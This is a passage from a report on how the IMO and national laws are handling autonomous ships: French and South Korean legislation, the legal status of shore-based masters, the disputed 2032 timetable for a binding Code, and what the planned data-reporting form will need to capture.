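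Some national laws have moved ahead of the treaties. France amended its transport code in 2021 to cover autonomous ships, whether or not seafarers are on board. South Korea described its rules to the joint working group in 2024, and its law promoting autonomous ships took effect in January 2025. The South Korean law works largely by exempting approved ships from ordinary requirements in designated areas. This is a sensible way to run trials, but one country's exemption from its crewing rules does not bind other countries on the ship's route.

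A flag State that wants to use shore masters will also have to decide how its other laws apply to them. The rules on limits on liability, protection from pollution claims, rights to wages and powers to keep order on board were all written for people who go to sea. For example, the Civil Liability Convention protects a tanker master as a member of the crew, but a shore master who never boards the ship may not count as one.

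### The timetable for a binding code

In May 2024 the Maritime Safety Committee planned to adopt the voluntary Code at its 2025 session, according to IACS (2026), the international association of classification societies. Adoption came a year later than planned, but the 2032 target for the binding version did not change, which leaves less time to learn from experience. Governments would have to adopt the binding text in 2030. In May 2026 several delegations called this unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group acknowledged that the date was ambitious but kept it, leaving room to change it later.

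The committee agreed to run the experience-building phase, but the working group did not have time to design it, so that job went to the committee's next session, MSC 112, in December 2026. There, a new working group was to draw up the framework, a standard form for reporting data and the specifications for a shared database. It was also to prepare requests for the other IMO bodies that have to review the Code. Delegations had asked in May for a system based on evidence that would not be too burdensome, especially for developing countries with few specialists.

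The contents of the reporting form will largely determine whether IMO can settle the question it postponed in 2023. A form that covered only accidents would provide little information about command, because most failures of attention or communication do no damage. To set conditions for one master to command several ships, governments would need to know how many ships each master had, how often a person took control, how long each connection was down and which fallback state the ship entered. They would also need to know how often masters rejected a voyage plan, and whether any master had two ships in difficulty at once.

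Companies that follow the Code will already have much of this in their logs. But the recommended minimum for keeping them is only 30 days, so the records of the first voyages could be gone before anyone asks for them.
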